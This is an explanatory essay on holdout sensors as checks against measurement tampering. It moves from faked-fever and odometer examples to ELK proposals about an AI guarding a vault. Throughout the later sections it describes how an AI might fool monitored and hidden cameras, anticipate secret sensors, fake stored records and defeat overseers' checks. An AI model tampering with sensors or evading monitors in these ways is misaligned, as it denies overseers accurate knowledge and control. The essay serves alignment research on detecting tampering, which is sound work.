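# Holdout sensors as a check on tampering

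## What a holdout sensor is and how it tests another sensor

A holdout sensor is an instrument that an overseer reads only to check another instrument, called the monitored sensor. The monitored sensor feeds the score, reward or rule that people use to judge a system, such as a factory, a car engine, a hospital patient or an AI model in training. The system does better when the monitored reading looks good. The holdout sensor measures the same thing, or something related to it, but its reading never counts toward the score. When the usual relationship between the two readings changes, one possible reason is that the system has interfered with the monitored sensor.

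Such interference is tampering, which means making a sensor show a good result without achieving it. In AI research, it is a form of reward hacking, in which agents exploit shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes reward hacking as a growing challenge as agents become more autonomous. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) focuses on cases where a system subverts several measurements at once, so that an outcome looks good when it is not. In one of its examples, a coding model rewarded for passing tests forces them to pass instead of doing the task.

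### A faked fever

Suppose a hospital ward lets patients keep their beds for as long as the thermometer under the tongue reads above 38.3 °C. Most of the patients have a fever, but one is well and fakes a fever in order to stay. Doctors call this factitious fever. Qureshi's *Factitious Fever* lists the ways people produce it with a thermometer: they apply heat to it, dip it in something hot, or swap it for one that already shows a high temperature.

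The oral thermometer is the monitored sensor, and the "good" reading is a high one, because it lets the patient keep the bed. The nurse could use a rectal thermometer or the patient's pulse as a holdout sensor, since both are related to the oral reading in a known way. *Clinical Methods* (1990), a textbook of clinical examination, puts oral temperature about 0.4 °C below blood temperature and rectal temperature about 0.5 °C above it, and gives the rule that the pulse rises by about 15 beats a minute for each degree of fever.

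If an oral reading of 39.1 °C is genuine, the blood is at about 39.5 °C, a rectal thermometer should show about 40.0 °C, and the heart should be beating 35 to 40 times a minute faster than usual. If the patient has a normal temperature of 37.0 °C and has been holding the thermometer against a cup of tea, the rectal thermometer will show about 37.5 °C and the pulse will be normal. Qureshi lists no fast pulse, no warmth of the skin, and a marked difference between the oral and rectal temperatures as grounds for suspicion.

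The expected relationship is how the two readings go together, with their normal noise, when nobody has tampered with them. Without knowing it, the nurse can't use one reading to check the other.

### Out of the score, not out of sight

Despite its name, a holdout sensor is one that people read, since it would be pointless otherwise. The nurse reads the rectal thermometer but doesn't use it to decide who keeps the bed.

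*Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post on how to find out what an AI model knows about tampering with its own sensors ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge), makes the same distinction. It uses a planner that chooses actions and a separate predictor that forecasts what every sensor will show. The set-up withholds the holdout readings from the planner while it plans, but trains the predictor on them like any others. This is meant to give the planner no incentive to fake the holdout readings. If the planner maximises a score that depends only on the monitored readings, a plan that fakes every reading in the building scores the same as one that fakes only the monitored ones, so the planner won't fake the others if doing so takes any resources it could use elsewhere.

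Holding a sensor out means that engineers don't optimise the system against its reading, that is, they don't train, reward or select the system by it. If the ward changes its rule so that the oral and the rectal thermometer must both read high, the patient has a reason to heat both, and the ward has two monitored sensors and no holdout. Something similar happens with used cars. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, urges buyers in its *Consumer Advisory* to compare the odometer with the mileage on the car's title, with its service records and with the wear on the pedals. Buyers are known to look at the title, and in the case behind the advisory two men were accused of rolling back odometers and selling the cars with doctored titles.

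A holdout sensor is closely related to a test set in machine learning. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting data into a training set and a test set the one simple trick the field depends on. Developers fit a model to the training set, then measure it on the test set, which played no part in the fitting. The test score is better evidence of how well the model performs than the training score because nobody has been trying to raise it.

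The comparison with a test set is imperfect, though, because a test set uses fresh examples to show whether success on the old ones was a fluke, while a holdout sensor observes the same event as the monitored sensor by another route. Researchers also use test sets to rank models, and Hardt notes the complaint that they overfit to these sets over time. The counterpart for sensors is leakage, meaning any route by which the holdout reading influences the system or the choice of system. Leakage doesn't require cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) illustrates on synthetic data how merely reusing an ordinary holdout set becomes dangerous.

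### Two hypotheses and two rates

The test starts from a good reading on the monitored sensor, since a bad one earns nothing and leaves little to check. Either the reading is honest, meaning that nobody tampered (hypothesis H), or somebody tampered (hypothesis T). The overseer then reads the holdout sensor, which either agrees with the monitored one within normal noise (A) or disagrees (D). Two rates determine what she can learn from this result.

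- The false alarm rate, f = P(D | H), is how often the sensors disagree although the reading is honest.
- The detection rate, d = P(D | T), is how often they disagree when somebody has tampered.

The quotient d/f is the likelihood ratio of a disagreement. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines the likelihood ratio of a test result as how many times more (or less) likely patients with a disease are to have that result than patients without it. As a rule of thumb, it counts ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances. By Bayes' rule, the odds of tampering after the check are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio of whichever result the overseer saw.

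P(T | D) / P(H | D) = P(T) / P(H) × d / f

P(T | A) / P(H | A) = P(T) / P(H) × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

The starting probability P(T) is the share of tampering among cases with a good monitored reading. It is usually higher than the share among all cases, because tampering is meant to produce a good reading. For example, if 5% of patients tamper and always get a high reading, and half of the honest patients have a fever, tampering accounts for nearly 10% of the high readings.

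This example uses a 10% prior probability of tampering and two invented rates: honest sensors disagree with the holdout 2% of the time, and tampered ones 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 good readings, the 100 that involve tampering produce 80 disagreements, and the 900 honest ones produce 18. Since 80 of the 98 disagreements come from tampering, a disagreement raises the probability of tampering from 10% to about 82%. The formula gives the same answer, because prior odds of 1/9 times a likelihood ratio of 40 equal 4.44, which is a probability of 0.82. Only 20 of the 902 agreements involve tampering, so an agreement lowers the probability to about 2%.

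That is a very useful check. It also depends heavily on the 80%.

### Carry-over

Suppose the nurse's holdout sensor is a second oral thermometer, which she keeps in her pocket. It exposes a patient who dips the first thermometer in his tea, but not one who takes a mouthful of tea just before she arrives, because his mouth then heats both thermometers. This works even if he doesn't know the second thermometer exists. It is an example of carry-over, in which tampering aimed at the monitored sensor also fools the holdout sensor, whether or not anyone intended it.

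If every tamperer drinks the tea, tampered readings disagree 2% of the time, the same as honest ones. The 1,000 good readings then yield 2 disagreements from tampering and 18 from honest noise, so tampering accounts for 10% of the disagreements. It also accounts for 10% of the agreements, 98 out of 980. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the nurse learns nothing from either result. Similarly, a doctor can learn almost nothing about a patient's lungs from some answers about smoking. In the data that Deeks and Altman use, 16.9% of patients with obstructive airway disease had a smoking history of 20 to 40 pack years (packs a day times years of smoking), as did 16.7% of patients without the disease.

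Most cases will lie somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of tampering that carries over, and assume for simplicity that tampering without carry-over always produces a disagreement, while tampering with carry-over produces one only at the honest rate. Then d = (1 − c) + c × f. With the prior at 10% and the false alarm rate at 2%, this gives:

| Share of tampering that carries over | Detection rate | Probability of tampering after a disagreement | Probability of tampering after an agreement |
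|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 2% |
| 50% | 51% | 74% | 5% |
| 90% | 12% | 40% | 9% |
| 100% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The evidence in the two right-hand columns weakens at different rates as carry-over increases. Under these assumptions, the likelihood ratio of an agreement is exactly *c*, so an agreement becomes less reassuring in direct proportion to carry-over. A disagreement keeps most of its weight as evidence even when half of all tampering carries over. An overseer who doubts her holdout sensor should therefore still take a mismatch seriously, but be cautious about treating a match as reassurance.

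How much carry-over to expect depends on where the tampering happens. Dipping the thermometer affects only that instrument, while drinking the tea heats the mouth, which both thermometers measure. A reader who commented on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* gave the example of a screen placed far enough from two cameras to fill the view of both. Another reader added that the problem gets worse as the number of monitored sensors grows. If the rule uses one thermometer, dipping it is easy. If the rule uses four oral thermometers, drinking tea is easier than dipping all four, and it also raises the reading on the fifth, which the nurse keeps in a pocket. The same reader suggested holding out a whole kind of data that takes separate work to fake. In the ward, that means the pulse, which hot tea in the mouth does little to change.

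### What the overseer has to know

Someone has to find out the value of each term in the formula. The false alarm rate comes from the expected relationship between the sensors, and even without tampering, two sensors can differ more than one might think. *Temporal Artery versus Bladder Thermometry during Adult Medical-Surgical Intensive Care Monitoring* compared 736 readings from a temporal artery thermometer with as many from a bladder thermometer, in 14 patients. The averages were only half a degree apart, at 37.2 °C and 37.7 °C, but the first thermometer showed 38.3 °C or more 49 times and the second 166 times. An alarm that went off whenever only one thermometer showed a fever would have gone off at least 117 times, or for 16% of the paired readings, although nobody had tampered with either thermometer. If the false alarm rate in the worked example were 16% instead of 2%, a disagreement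 would raise the probability of tampering from 10% to only 36%. Subtracting the known half-degree difference before comparing the readings would solve much of this problem.

An overseer can measure the false alarm rate on a trusted set, cases she understands well enough to be sure that no tampering took place. Any disagreement between the sensors on these cases is a false alarm. But trusted cases tend to be easy (Roger and colleagues define theirs that way), and the sensors may be noisier on hard ones.

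A trusted set contains no tampering, so the overseer can't use it to estimate the detection rate. For that, she has to know how tampering would change the relationship between the sensors. She can stage some tampering and observe the result, reason from how the instruments work, or study cases where the truth is on record. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* proposes planting opportunities for reward hacking in test environments so that researchers can tell for certain whether an agent took them. The direction of the change matters as well as the size. Heat on an oral thermometer pushes its reading above the rectal one, reversing the normal order, so a one-degree gap in that direction is far more suspicious than a one-degree gap in the usual direction. Deeks and Altman warn that forcing a graded result into a yes or no can throw information away. An overseer can instead give each size of gap its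 own likelihood ratio.

Tampering can also make the sensors agree too well. If a patient gets hold of the chart and writes in a rectal temperature exactly 0.9 °C above every oral one, the readings lack the noise that honest ones would show. Then d is smaller than f, and the nurse should worry when the readings agree. The check is informative whenever d and f differ, but the nurse has to know which is larger to interpret the result.

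Carry-over is the hardest of these to estimate. Past catches are a poor guide because a holdout sensor mostly exposes tampering that does not carry over to it. A ward that has caught ten dippers and no tea-drinkers may still have many tea-drinkers, or none.

The probability of tampering also depends on the prior, which has nothing to do with the sensors. *A stepwise diagnostic framework for recurrent unexplained fever in adults* cites a retrospective study that put factitious fever at 2.2%. With that prior, the same likelihood ratio of 40 raises the probability of tampering to 47%. That is too low to support an accusation, but high enough to justify taking the temperature again with somebody watching.

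### Faulty holdouts and bad outcomes

A mismatch between two readings does not show which one is wrong. Bladder thermometers become inaccurate when the patient produces little urine, according to *Core Temperature Measurement*. *Clinical Methods* lists diseases in which the pulse does not rise with the fever as expected, and drugs called beta blockers can also keep it from rising. All of these cases add to the false alarm rate, and a holdout sensor that fails often can make a check useless even if tampering with the other sensor never affects it.

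Agreement has a different limit, which is that it checks the sensor and not the outcome. Some of Qureshi's patients left the thermometer alone and gave themselves a real fever by injecting bacterial cultures or milk, or by taking drugs that cause fever. An oral and a rectal thermometer would both have correctly shown a high temperature, but the doctor would still have been wrong to look for an illness that had come on by itself. One can call this tampering with complete carry-over, or say that the thermometer was never measuring what the doctor cared about. The same limit applies with honest patients. Two thermometers that agree on 39 °C establish that the temperature is 39 °C, but according to *Clinical Methods*, the height of a fever has little diagnostic significance.

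Roger and colleagues call a case in which every monitored reading is good but the outcome is bad a fake positive. A holdout sensor can expose a fake positive only if some evidence of the bad outcome reaches it. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* mentions a simple way this might fail, in which someone leaves the cameras in a vault untouched and replaces the real diamond with a fake. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an extreme case, in which an army of tiny machines replaces the objects in a room with look-alikes and reproduces the result of almost any experiment on them. No possible sensor would reveal the exchange. ARC claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely. Under such tampering, every holdout sensor would fall in the bottom row of the table, so adding more would not help.

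## A second camera the AI does not know about

The proposal to check an AI with a holdout sensor grew out of a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, ARC, December 2021). In it, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but she can't operate the building's many actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so she has an AI operate them.

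The AI chooses its actions using a model called the predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, and predicts the video the camera would show afterwards. People watch these videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe. Developers train another model to imitate those judgements, and the AI searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video would satisfy a human judge.

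The camera, S1, is the monitored sensor, because the AI's score depends on what a person would conclude from its picture. A plan that traps the thief scores well, but so does a plan that lets him leave with the diamond and feeds S1 a picture of it on its pedestal. The owner can't tell these plans apart by reading them, because the sequences of actions are too complicated to follow. If faking the picture is easier than stopping the thief, the search may well select the plan that fakes it.

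The owner could install more cameras, perhaps watching one another, and have people judge all the images together. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently capable AI and because they dislike the prospect of a world in which people must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it. In their view, a person who enters the vault and writes a report on what he finds is another sensor. They worry most about the case where the AI incapacitates him and writes the report itself.

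### Two ways to answer a question

ARC would rather ask the AI what happened. If the predictor correctly forecasts that S1 will still show the diamond after the thief has taken it, its calculations must account for both the theft and the false picture. So developers give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people are confident of the right answer.

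Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing only the predicted video and the list of actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator will say that the diamond is gone from the second.

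On the easy cases, people believe what is true, so the two reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favour either one. If people make even a few labelling mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. An AI that relies on a human simulator has the same reason to tamper as before, since a plan that would fool a person also gets a good report.

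### A sensor on a closed circuit

John Maxwell, who wrote a response to ARC's report, suggested a way of finding out whether any given remedy has worked:

1. Developers train the AI by a method that they hope will make it guard the diamond. The score depends on S1.
2. They install another sensor, S2, in the vault. It runs on a closed circuit, and the AI's model of the vault doesn't include it.
3. They let the AI run the vault and watch S2 in secret.
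4. If S1 shows a diamond on the pedestal and S2 shows an empty one, the training method has probably failed.

S2 is there to test the training method, not to make the AI honest, and it is useful because the AI doesn't know about it. The AI evaluates plans using its own model of the vault, so if that model doesn't include S2, faking S2's reading can't make any plan look better. Maxwell therefore guessed that the AI would fake S1's reading and leave S2 alone.

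Secrecy removes the motive for fooling S2, but the AI may still fool it by accident. In one illustration from the ELK contest, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera between two frames. A second camera on the opposite wall would show him behind the screen. But a good replica left on the pedestal would fool both cameras, as the mouthful of tea fooled both thermometers. Detecting the replica would take a different kind of sensor, such as a scale under the pedestal if the replica has the wrong weight.

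Maxwell named two conditions that would defeat the check if both held. The AI's model of the vault might include S2 despite everyone's efforts, and the AI's learned scoring function might depend on what a person with access to *all* the known sensors would think. If the AI knows about S2 but gains nothing by fooling it, there are separate grounds for trust.

He added that the scoring condition becomes more likely if developers keep looking at S2 while they work on the AI. He compared this to machine learning, where developers use a development set to compare versions of a model and keep a test set for the end. If they consult the test set whenever they change something, it becomes another development set. In the vault example, the developers might throw away each version of the AI that S2 exposes and try again until one passes.

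Repeated selection can ruin the check even if no version of the AI learns that S2 exists. Suppose developers try ten training methods, all of which produce an AI that tampers, and each AI has an independent 20% chance of fooling S2 by accident. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If one does, the developers will keep it, even though it passed only because S2 missed its tampering.

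### A simulated human who sees everything

Paul Christiano replied to Maxwell in the ARC post that also describes the army of tiny machines. He mainly worries that training will produce a better human simulator, one that would predict the readings of every sensor in the vault, including S2, and then work out what a person who saw them all would conclude. Such a simulator would give a bad score to a plan that fooled only S1, so the AI would look for plans that also fooled S2.

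That seems to require the AI to know about a sensor that people have deliberately hidden. Christiano thinks it may find out easily, by noticing the sensor or by learning enough about the developers' past behaviour to guess where they would put one. Predicting another reading need not be hard either, because a model that understands the room well enough to predict one camera already knows most of what it needs to predict the next. The AI also doesn't have to be right about which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can work out what a sensor in a given spot would show and imagine giving the reading to the human.

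Christiano and colleagues had already made a similar argument in their report. They considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive other people watching, and then label the results himself, since he would know about tricks that the watchers missed. A reporter that simulates the watchers would get some of these cases wrong. A reporter that simulates a person who checks for every trick a human could think of would get them right, but it would still miss tricks that no human could think of. In both arguments, giving the labeller better information makes the simulated human better informed, but the reporter still doesn't translate what the predictor knows.

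However, the check Maxwell proposed differs from the one Christiano attacked. In Christiano's version, the people who answer the training questions see S2's readings first. The readings influence the labels, so S2 is no longer strictly a holdout sensor, and training tends to favor a reporter that takes it into account. In Maxwell's version, the developers use S2 only to see how training has turned out. If the labels come from people who saw only S1, a reporter that simulates people who saw both sensors has no advantage, and it does worse whenever S2 would have changed their minds. If the training data contain no such cases, it fits as well as a reporter that simulates people who saw only S1, and it is hard to say which one would emerge. Christiano's argument is therefore strong against using S2 for labels but much weaker against watching it in secret, at least until the developers start retraining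 the AI because of what they saw.

As with the tiny machines, he claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how probable they are. This follows from ARC's method, a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a consistent situation in which it fails. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy. Christiano and colleagues use this strict standard because they fear that a strategy that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another.

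The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced a retroactive $2,000 award to Maxwell and required later proposals to handle the relevant counterexamples. The organisation thought that better data alone probably couldn't solve the problem, and that a successful method would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. A hidden sensor is a way of getting better data, but Maxwell offered S2 as an imperfect means of detection, which can be useful without meeting a worst-case standard.

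### How much depends on the secret

An overseer deciding whether to trust a particular AI needs a probability, and Christiano's argument doesn't give her one. She can still work out how much depends on it. Let *q* be the chance that an AI which tampers has allowed for S2 and fools it every time. If it hasn't allowed for S2, let *a* be the chance that its tampering in any one run fools S2 by accident, independently of the other runs. With the same simplifying assumptions as in the thermometer example, the likelihood ratio after *n* runs in which the sensors agree is:

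q + (1 − q) × aⁿ

Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the AI tampers, and suppose *a* is 20%. These invented numbers show what happens as she becomes less sure that the AI doesn't know about the second camera.

| Chance that a tampering AI allows for S2 | Probability of tampering after one agreement | Probability of tampering after five agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | under 0.01% |
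| 10% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Repeating the check helps rule out accidents, since an AI that doesn't know about S2 is unlikely to fool it by luck five times in a row. But repetition doesn't help against an AI that has allowed for S2, because that AI passes every time. With *q* at 30%, a thousand agreements would still leave the probability of tampering at 3.2%. To lower it further, the overseer needs evidence that S2 is still secret, or another sensor that the AI is unlikely to have allowed for even if it has allowed for S2.

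A disagreement between the cameras keeps much more of its value as evidence, as it did with the thermometers. With *q* at 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%, one disagreement raises the probability of tampering from 10% to about 76%.

### Old data and a dull recording

Maxwell gave two replies to the objection that the AI would take S2 into account. Both assume that developers control the data the AI receives.

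His simpler suggestion is to train the AI only on data from before S2 went up, and to leave out information about the developers' past actions. The AI would then be unlikely to deliberately account for that specific sensor. This handles the clues Christiano mentioned during training, but it deals less well with general knowledge. As Christiano pointed out in the discussion that followed, an AI can hardly know much about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones, and it can then suspect a hidden one without any evidence. Old training data also doesn't help if the AI plans from live observations, since it may see S2 on the wall while running the vault.

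The restriction on data also causes practical problems. The overseer needs recordings from both sensors to learn how their readings should relate, and she has to keep those recordings away from the AI, perhaps by making them in a copy of the vault. If S2 then detects tampering and the developers retrain the AI on data from the new period, those data may contain traces of S2, so the next test will need a new sensor.

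Maxwell's other reply changes the score instead of hiding the sensor. Write A for the AI's actions. Developers train a function F₂(A, S1, S2) to say where the diamond is, using staged cases in which S2 contradicts what A and S1 suggest, and in which the only way to get the right answer is to believe S2. They then define the function that scores the AI as

F₁(A, S1) = F₂(A, S1, B)

where B is a fixed recording in which S2 registers nothing of interest. Whatever the AI does, the scorer receives B in place of S2's real reading. So the AI can't improve its score by interfering with S2, even if it knows exactly where S2 is.

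This answers Christiano's objection better, because it no longer matters whether the AI can predict S2. But it relies on a lack of incentive instead of secrecy, and it has its own difficulty, which depends on what S2 records. If S2 is a camera aimed at the pedestal, B is a recording of an undisturbed diamond. F₂ has learned to favor S2 over S1 as evidence about the pedestal, so F₁ will report that the diamond is safe whatever the AI does, and the score becomes useless. If S2 is a microphone in the corridor, B is silence, and F₁ still has to rely on S1 for information about the diamond. The score then works if F₂ can interpret a silent corridor while S1 shows a struggle with a thief. But the microphone will catch only thefts that make a noise in the corridor. The trick, which Maxwell himself called half-baked, seems to work best for sensors that bear on the diamond indirectly, but those are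 also the ones most likely to miss a theft.

Neither reply helps with a replica on the pedestal if S2 is another camera.

### Sensors that nobody has built

Maxwell also proposed using sensors that don't exist, which an AI can't physically interfere with. Developers would move a real camera around the vault at random and train a model to predict its picture from the AI's actions, the other data, and the camera's latitude, longitude, height and three orientation angles. The trained model could then predict the picture from any position, including those where no camera has ever been. Developers could extend it to sound and touch, and eventually describe the sensor they want in words.

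They could then search for what Maxwell called a pivotal sensor, a hypothetical sensor whose predicted reading would change a person's verdict from "diamond safe" to "diamond stolen". For example, touch sensors in the floor might show that a visitor left heavier than they arrived, by exactly the weight of the diamond.

Christiano doubts such predictions because all the training data come from installed sensors. Suppose that the model can tell which sensors exist. Given a description of one that doesn't, it might predict what that sensor would have shown, which is what the developers want. Or it might predict what the dataset would contain if someone had typed in a description of a nonexistent sensor. The two predictions are the same for every real sensor, so both fit the training data equally well. Christiano finds it quite plausible that a model with a good understanding of the world would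 treat the description as a sign that something odd is going on, because it would otherwise have to reason as if a nonexistent sensor existed.

The doubt assumes that the model can tell real sensors from imaginary ones. A model that can't tell them apart can't treat them differently, so Maxwell's scheme might well work for a weak model with ordinary cameras in random places. Christiano has a further objection that applies even if the prediction is perfect. If the AI in the vault searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds, it would have found and tampered with the hypothetical sensor too, had it existed, so the correct prediction of what that sensor would have shown is a faked picture.

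Maxwell replied that developers could train the model to ignore a sensor's absence. They would film the empty wall, then put up a microphone and film the same scene while recording sound. They would then train the model to predict the recording from the *earlier* film, which shows no microphone. A model that predicted no reading because the microphone was absent would do badly. For sensors that nobody can build, developers could write the readings themselves. For example, someone could show a nine of hearts to the camera and lay it face down on the table, and the developers would record "nine of hearts" as the output of an imaginary X-ray device.

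Christiano answered that the model might learn to predict whatever process produced those readings. With the playing card, it could learn to predict what an X-ray device would show or what a developer who had watched the film would write down. The two agree whenever the developer knows which card it is, but they differ when somebody has switched the card without the developer noticing, which is the sort of case people would want the device for. So for sensors whose readings people have to make up, the proposal runs into the human simulator problem again.

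### Sensors built after the fact

The AI may also fail to plan for real sensors that people build after it has acted. Christiano considers a version in which a separate AI helps the owner look for signs that something is wrong, perhaps by showing her how to build an X-ray machine that reveals the room is empty.

Christiano sees two ways for this to go wrong. The AI in the vault may have taken control of whatever equipment the owner would use to carry out the experiment or record its result, so that no experiment reveals the theft. Or the experiment may itself be tampering that produces convincing evidence of a theft that never took place. The length of an experiment may not separate real exposures from fabricated ones, because revealing existing tampering can take more steps than fabricating evidence of it from nothing, so the most heavily tampered vault can look the least suspicious. In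 his example, tampering that takes the AI 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. A simple job of 200 steps then takes only 10 to undo, but a job of more than 2,100 steps takes more than 200, which is longer than doing the simple job from scratch.

Another of ARC's prizewinners disputed the claim that no possible sensor could detect some kinds of tampering. He argued that even an army of tiny machines has to be built, and that a small enough sensor in the right place ought to detect the construction before the machines are all active and have disposed of the sensor. This seems right for a sensor already running at the time, but much less so for one that arrives later. The owner would also still need to know where to look.

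The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is more favourable to sensors. It considers what people could do with many redundant sensors if there were no efficient way to recognise tampering from inside a model. They could review the recorded actions and observations with help from other AI systems and reject anything avoidably strange, so they wouldn't need a sensor that reliably detects theft. ARC notes that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding without leaving any trace. However, every reading is stored on some computer, and an AI that had seized control could alter the stored data whatever the sensor had originally shown. ARC also warns that if people keep improving their measurements step by step, they may get AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

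## A sensor the AI knows about but is not scored on

Maxwell's test stops working if the AI's model of the vault comes to include the second camera. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth deliberately includes the extra sensor in the model. His version relies on the AI having nothing to gain by fooling the sensor.

Wentworth also asks a narrower question than ARC, which wanted a reporter that answers questions in ordinary language. He thinks training an honest reporter is about as hard as training an honest question-answerer of any kind, and that access to the predictor's internal calculations doesn't make it much easier. He only wants to know whether the predictor expects a plan to break the link between what the sensors show and what is in the room, for instance by putting a screen in front of the camera.

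### How the planner chooses

Wentworth's predictor forecasts the readings of every sensor, while his planner searches for a plan using only the forecasts for the monitored ones. With words in place of his subscripts, the planner's rule is:

A* = argmax over A of E[ u(Later) | do(A* = A), Earlier ]

- A is a candidate plan, meaning a sequence of actions for the vault, and A* is the plan that the planner picks.
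- *Earlier* stands for the monitored readings from before the plan begins, and *Later* for the monitored readings after it.
- u is the utility function, which turns the later monitored readings into a score. It might give 1 if the footage still shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't.
- E is the expected value, the average of u over all the futures that the predictor considers possible, weighted by their probability.
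- do(A* = A) means that the vault carries out plan A because the planner chose it. In ordinary records, slammed doors are evidence of a thief, since the vault usually slams them when it has seen one. Choosing to slam them doesn't make a thief more likely.
- "argmax over A" picks out the plan with the highest expected score.

Wentworth assumes that a plan can't change readings from before it began, and that the predictor's forecasts reflect this. The predictor forecasts the holdout readings, written *Hold*, jointly with the monitored ones, but the planner's rule does not include *Hold*.

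The owner makes her check before the vault does anything. She uses the predictor to forecast both sets of readings under the chosen plan, then compares them. If the monitored camera is forecast to show a diamond and the holdout camera an empty pedestal, the forecast implies tampering, and she can reject the plan before the diamond leaves the room. Maxwell's owner, who watches a real second camera, finds out only once the plan is under way.

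Forecasts also help with noise. A single disagreement between the real sensors might be a glitch, but the owner can have the predictor generate a thousand possible futures for the same plan and count the disagreements. If honest plans produce about 20 and this one produces 950, she can rule out a glitch. She has to compare the two readings within each future, because averaging each sensor separately could hide a mismatch.

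If developers trained the predictor on uneventful days, it has to extrapolate to forecast what a holdout sensor shows during tampering, so those forecasts may be inaccurate. The check also can't catch tampering that the predictor doesn't foresee.

### Why fooling the holdout earns nothing

Because *Hold* is missing from the rule, the planner is indifferent between faking only the monitored camera and faking every camera, and any trade-off favors the smaller fake. Suppose the fake succeeds 99% of the time when all the vault's robots work on the monitored picture, and 98% of the time when one of them is sent to deal with the holdout. The planner then keeps all the robots on the monitored picture. It also has no reason to be subtle, since looking suspicious to a person doesn't lower its score.

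Indifference alone doesn't protect the holdout. If the vault has robots to spare, the two plans tie, and the choice depends on how the search breaks ties. A search that tries plans at random could easily settle on one that fools every sensor, if such plans are common. The argument works only if fooling the holdout too has some disadvantage for the AI, however small.

Unlike Maxwell's test, this one doesn't need secrecy. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues describe could take a hidden sensor into account because it draws on the predictor's calculations. Wentworth's utility function receives only the later monitored readings, so it must give the same score to any two plans that produce the same monitored readings, however much the predictor has worked out about the holdout. If developers also gave the function the actions or the predictor's calculations, it could take the holdout into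 account.

The owner's behaviour can also restore the incentive to fool the holdout camera. Suppose she watches the real holdout camera while the plan runs, and sends a guard to tear down the screen if the cameras disagree. The monitored camera will then show an empty pedestal, which lowers the score. A predictor that models her habits accurately will forecast this, so the planner will rank a plan that fools both cameras higher, even though *Hold* is still not in its rule. She can avoid the problem by comparing only the forecasts, or by not looking at the real holdout readings until after the last monitored reading that counts towards the score.

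Rejecting plans until one passes has a similar effect, since it selects plans by their holdout readings. Researchers disagree about how often an overseer can act on such a check before it stops being useful.

### One screen in front of two cameras

The main objection to this argument is that tampering aimed at one sensor may carry over to the other. The reader of *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* who gave the example of a distant screen was imagining two identical cameras on the ceiling. Without tampering, their pictures should match except for a small shift, because the cameras are in slightly different places. A distant screen may barely change that relationship, even if the planner has a reason to fool only one camera.

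A hypothetical example shows why the distance matters. If the cameras are ten centimetres apart and point straight down at a diamond three metres below, and each pixel covers a tenth of a degree, the diamond's position differs by about 19 pixels between the two pictures.

| Where the screen is | What the cameras show |
|---|---|
| 5 cm below one camera | One shows the fake, the other shows the real room |
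| 1 m below both cameras | Both show a diamond, shifted by about 57 pixels |
| 10 cm above the pedestal | Both show a diamond, shifted by about 20 pixels |

If the owner asks only whether both cameras show a diamond, she catches the first screen and misses the other two. If she knows the shift should be 19 pixels, she also catches the second screen, because a picture on a nearby screen shifts more than a diamond on a distant pedestal. The third screen produces a shift within a pixel of the correct one, so she would probably miss it.

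The planner has no reason to consider how its choice of screen affects the holdout. It might choose the third screen simply because a robot can stand it on the floor, while the first has to hang from the ceiling. Wentworth's argument shows that the planner won't make an extra effort to fool the holdout, but not that the easiest way of fooling the monitored camera will leave the holdout unaffected.

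### When more cameras make the check worse

The other reader warned that carry-over gets worse as the number of monitored sensors grows. This is because each extra camera adds to the work of faking the pictures separately, while a counterfeit diamond takes the same effort to make however many cameras there are.

Suppose faking one camera's feed takes 3 units of effort, making a counterfeit diamond takes 10, and the planner picks the trick that needs the least effort to make all the monitored cameras show a diamond. The owner also has one holdout camera.

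| Monitored cameras | Cost of faking every monitored feed | Cheapest trick | What the holdout camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Fake the feed | Empty pedestal |
| 2 | 6 | Fake the feeds | Empty pedestal |
| 3 | 9 | Fake the feeds | Empty pedestal |
| 4 | 12 | Counterfeit, for 10 | A diamond |

With up to three monitored cameras, Wentworth's argument works as intended. Faking the holdout's feed as well would take another 3 units and earn nothing, so the planner doesn't do it, and the holdout exposes the theft. With four, the counterfeit takes fewer units than any other trick, and it fools the holdout camera without adding any.

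An owner who kept adding cameras could easily misread this. She would catch the planner with the first camera, and again after adding a second and a third. After she added a fourth, every camera would show a diamond, and she might conclude that she had solved the problem. The Alignment Research Center had this kind of abrupt failure in mind when it warned against improving measurements step by step.

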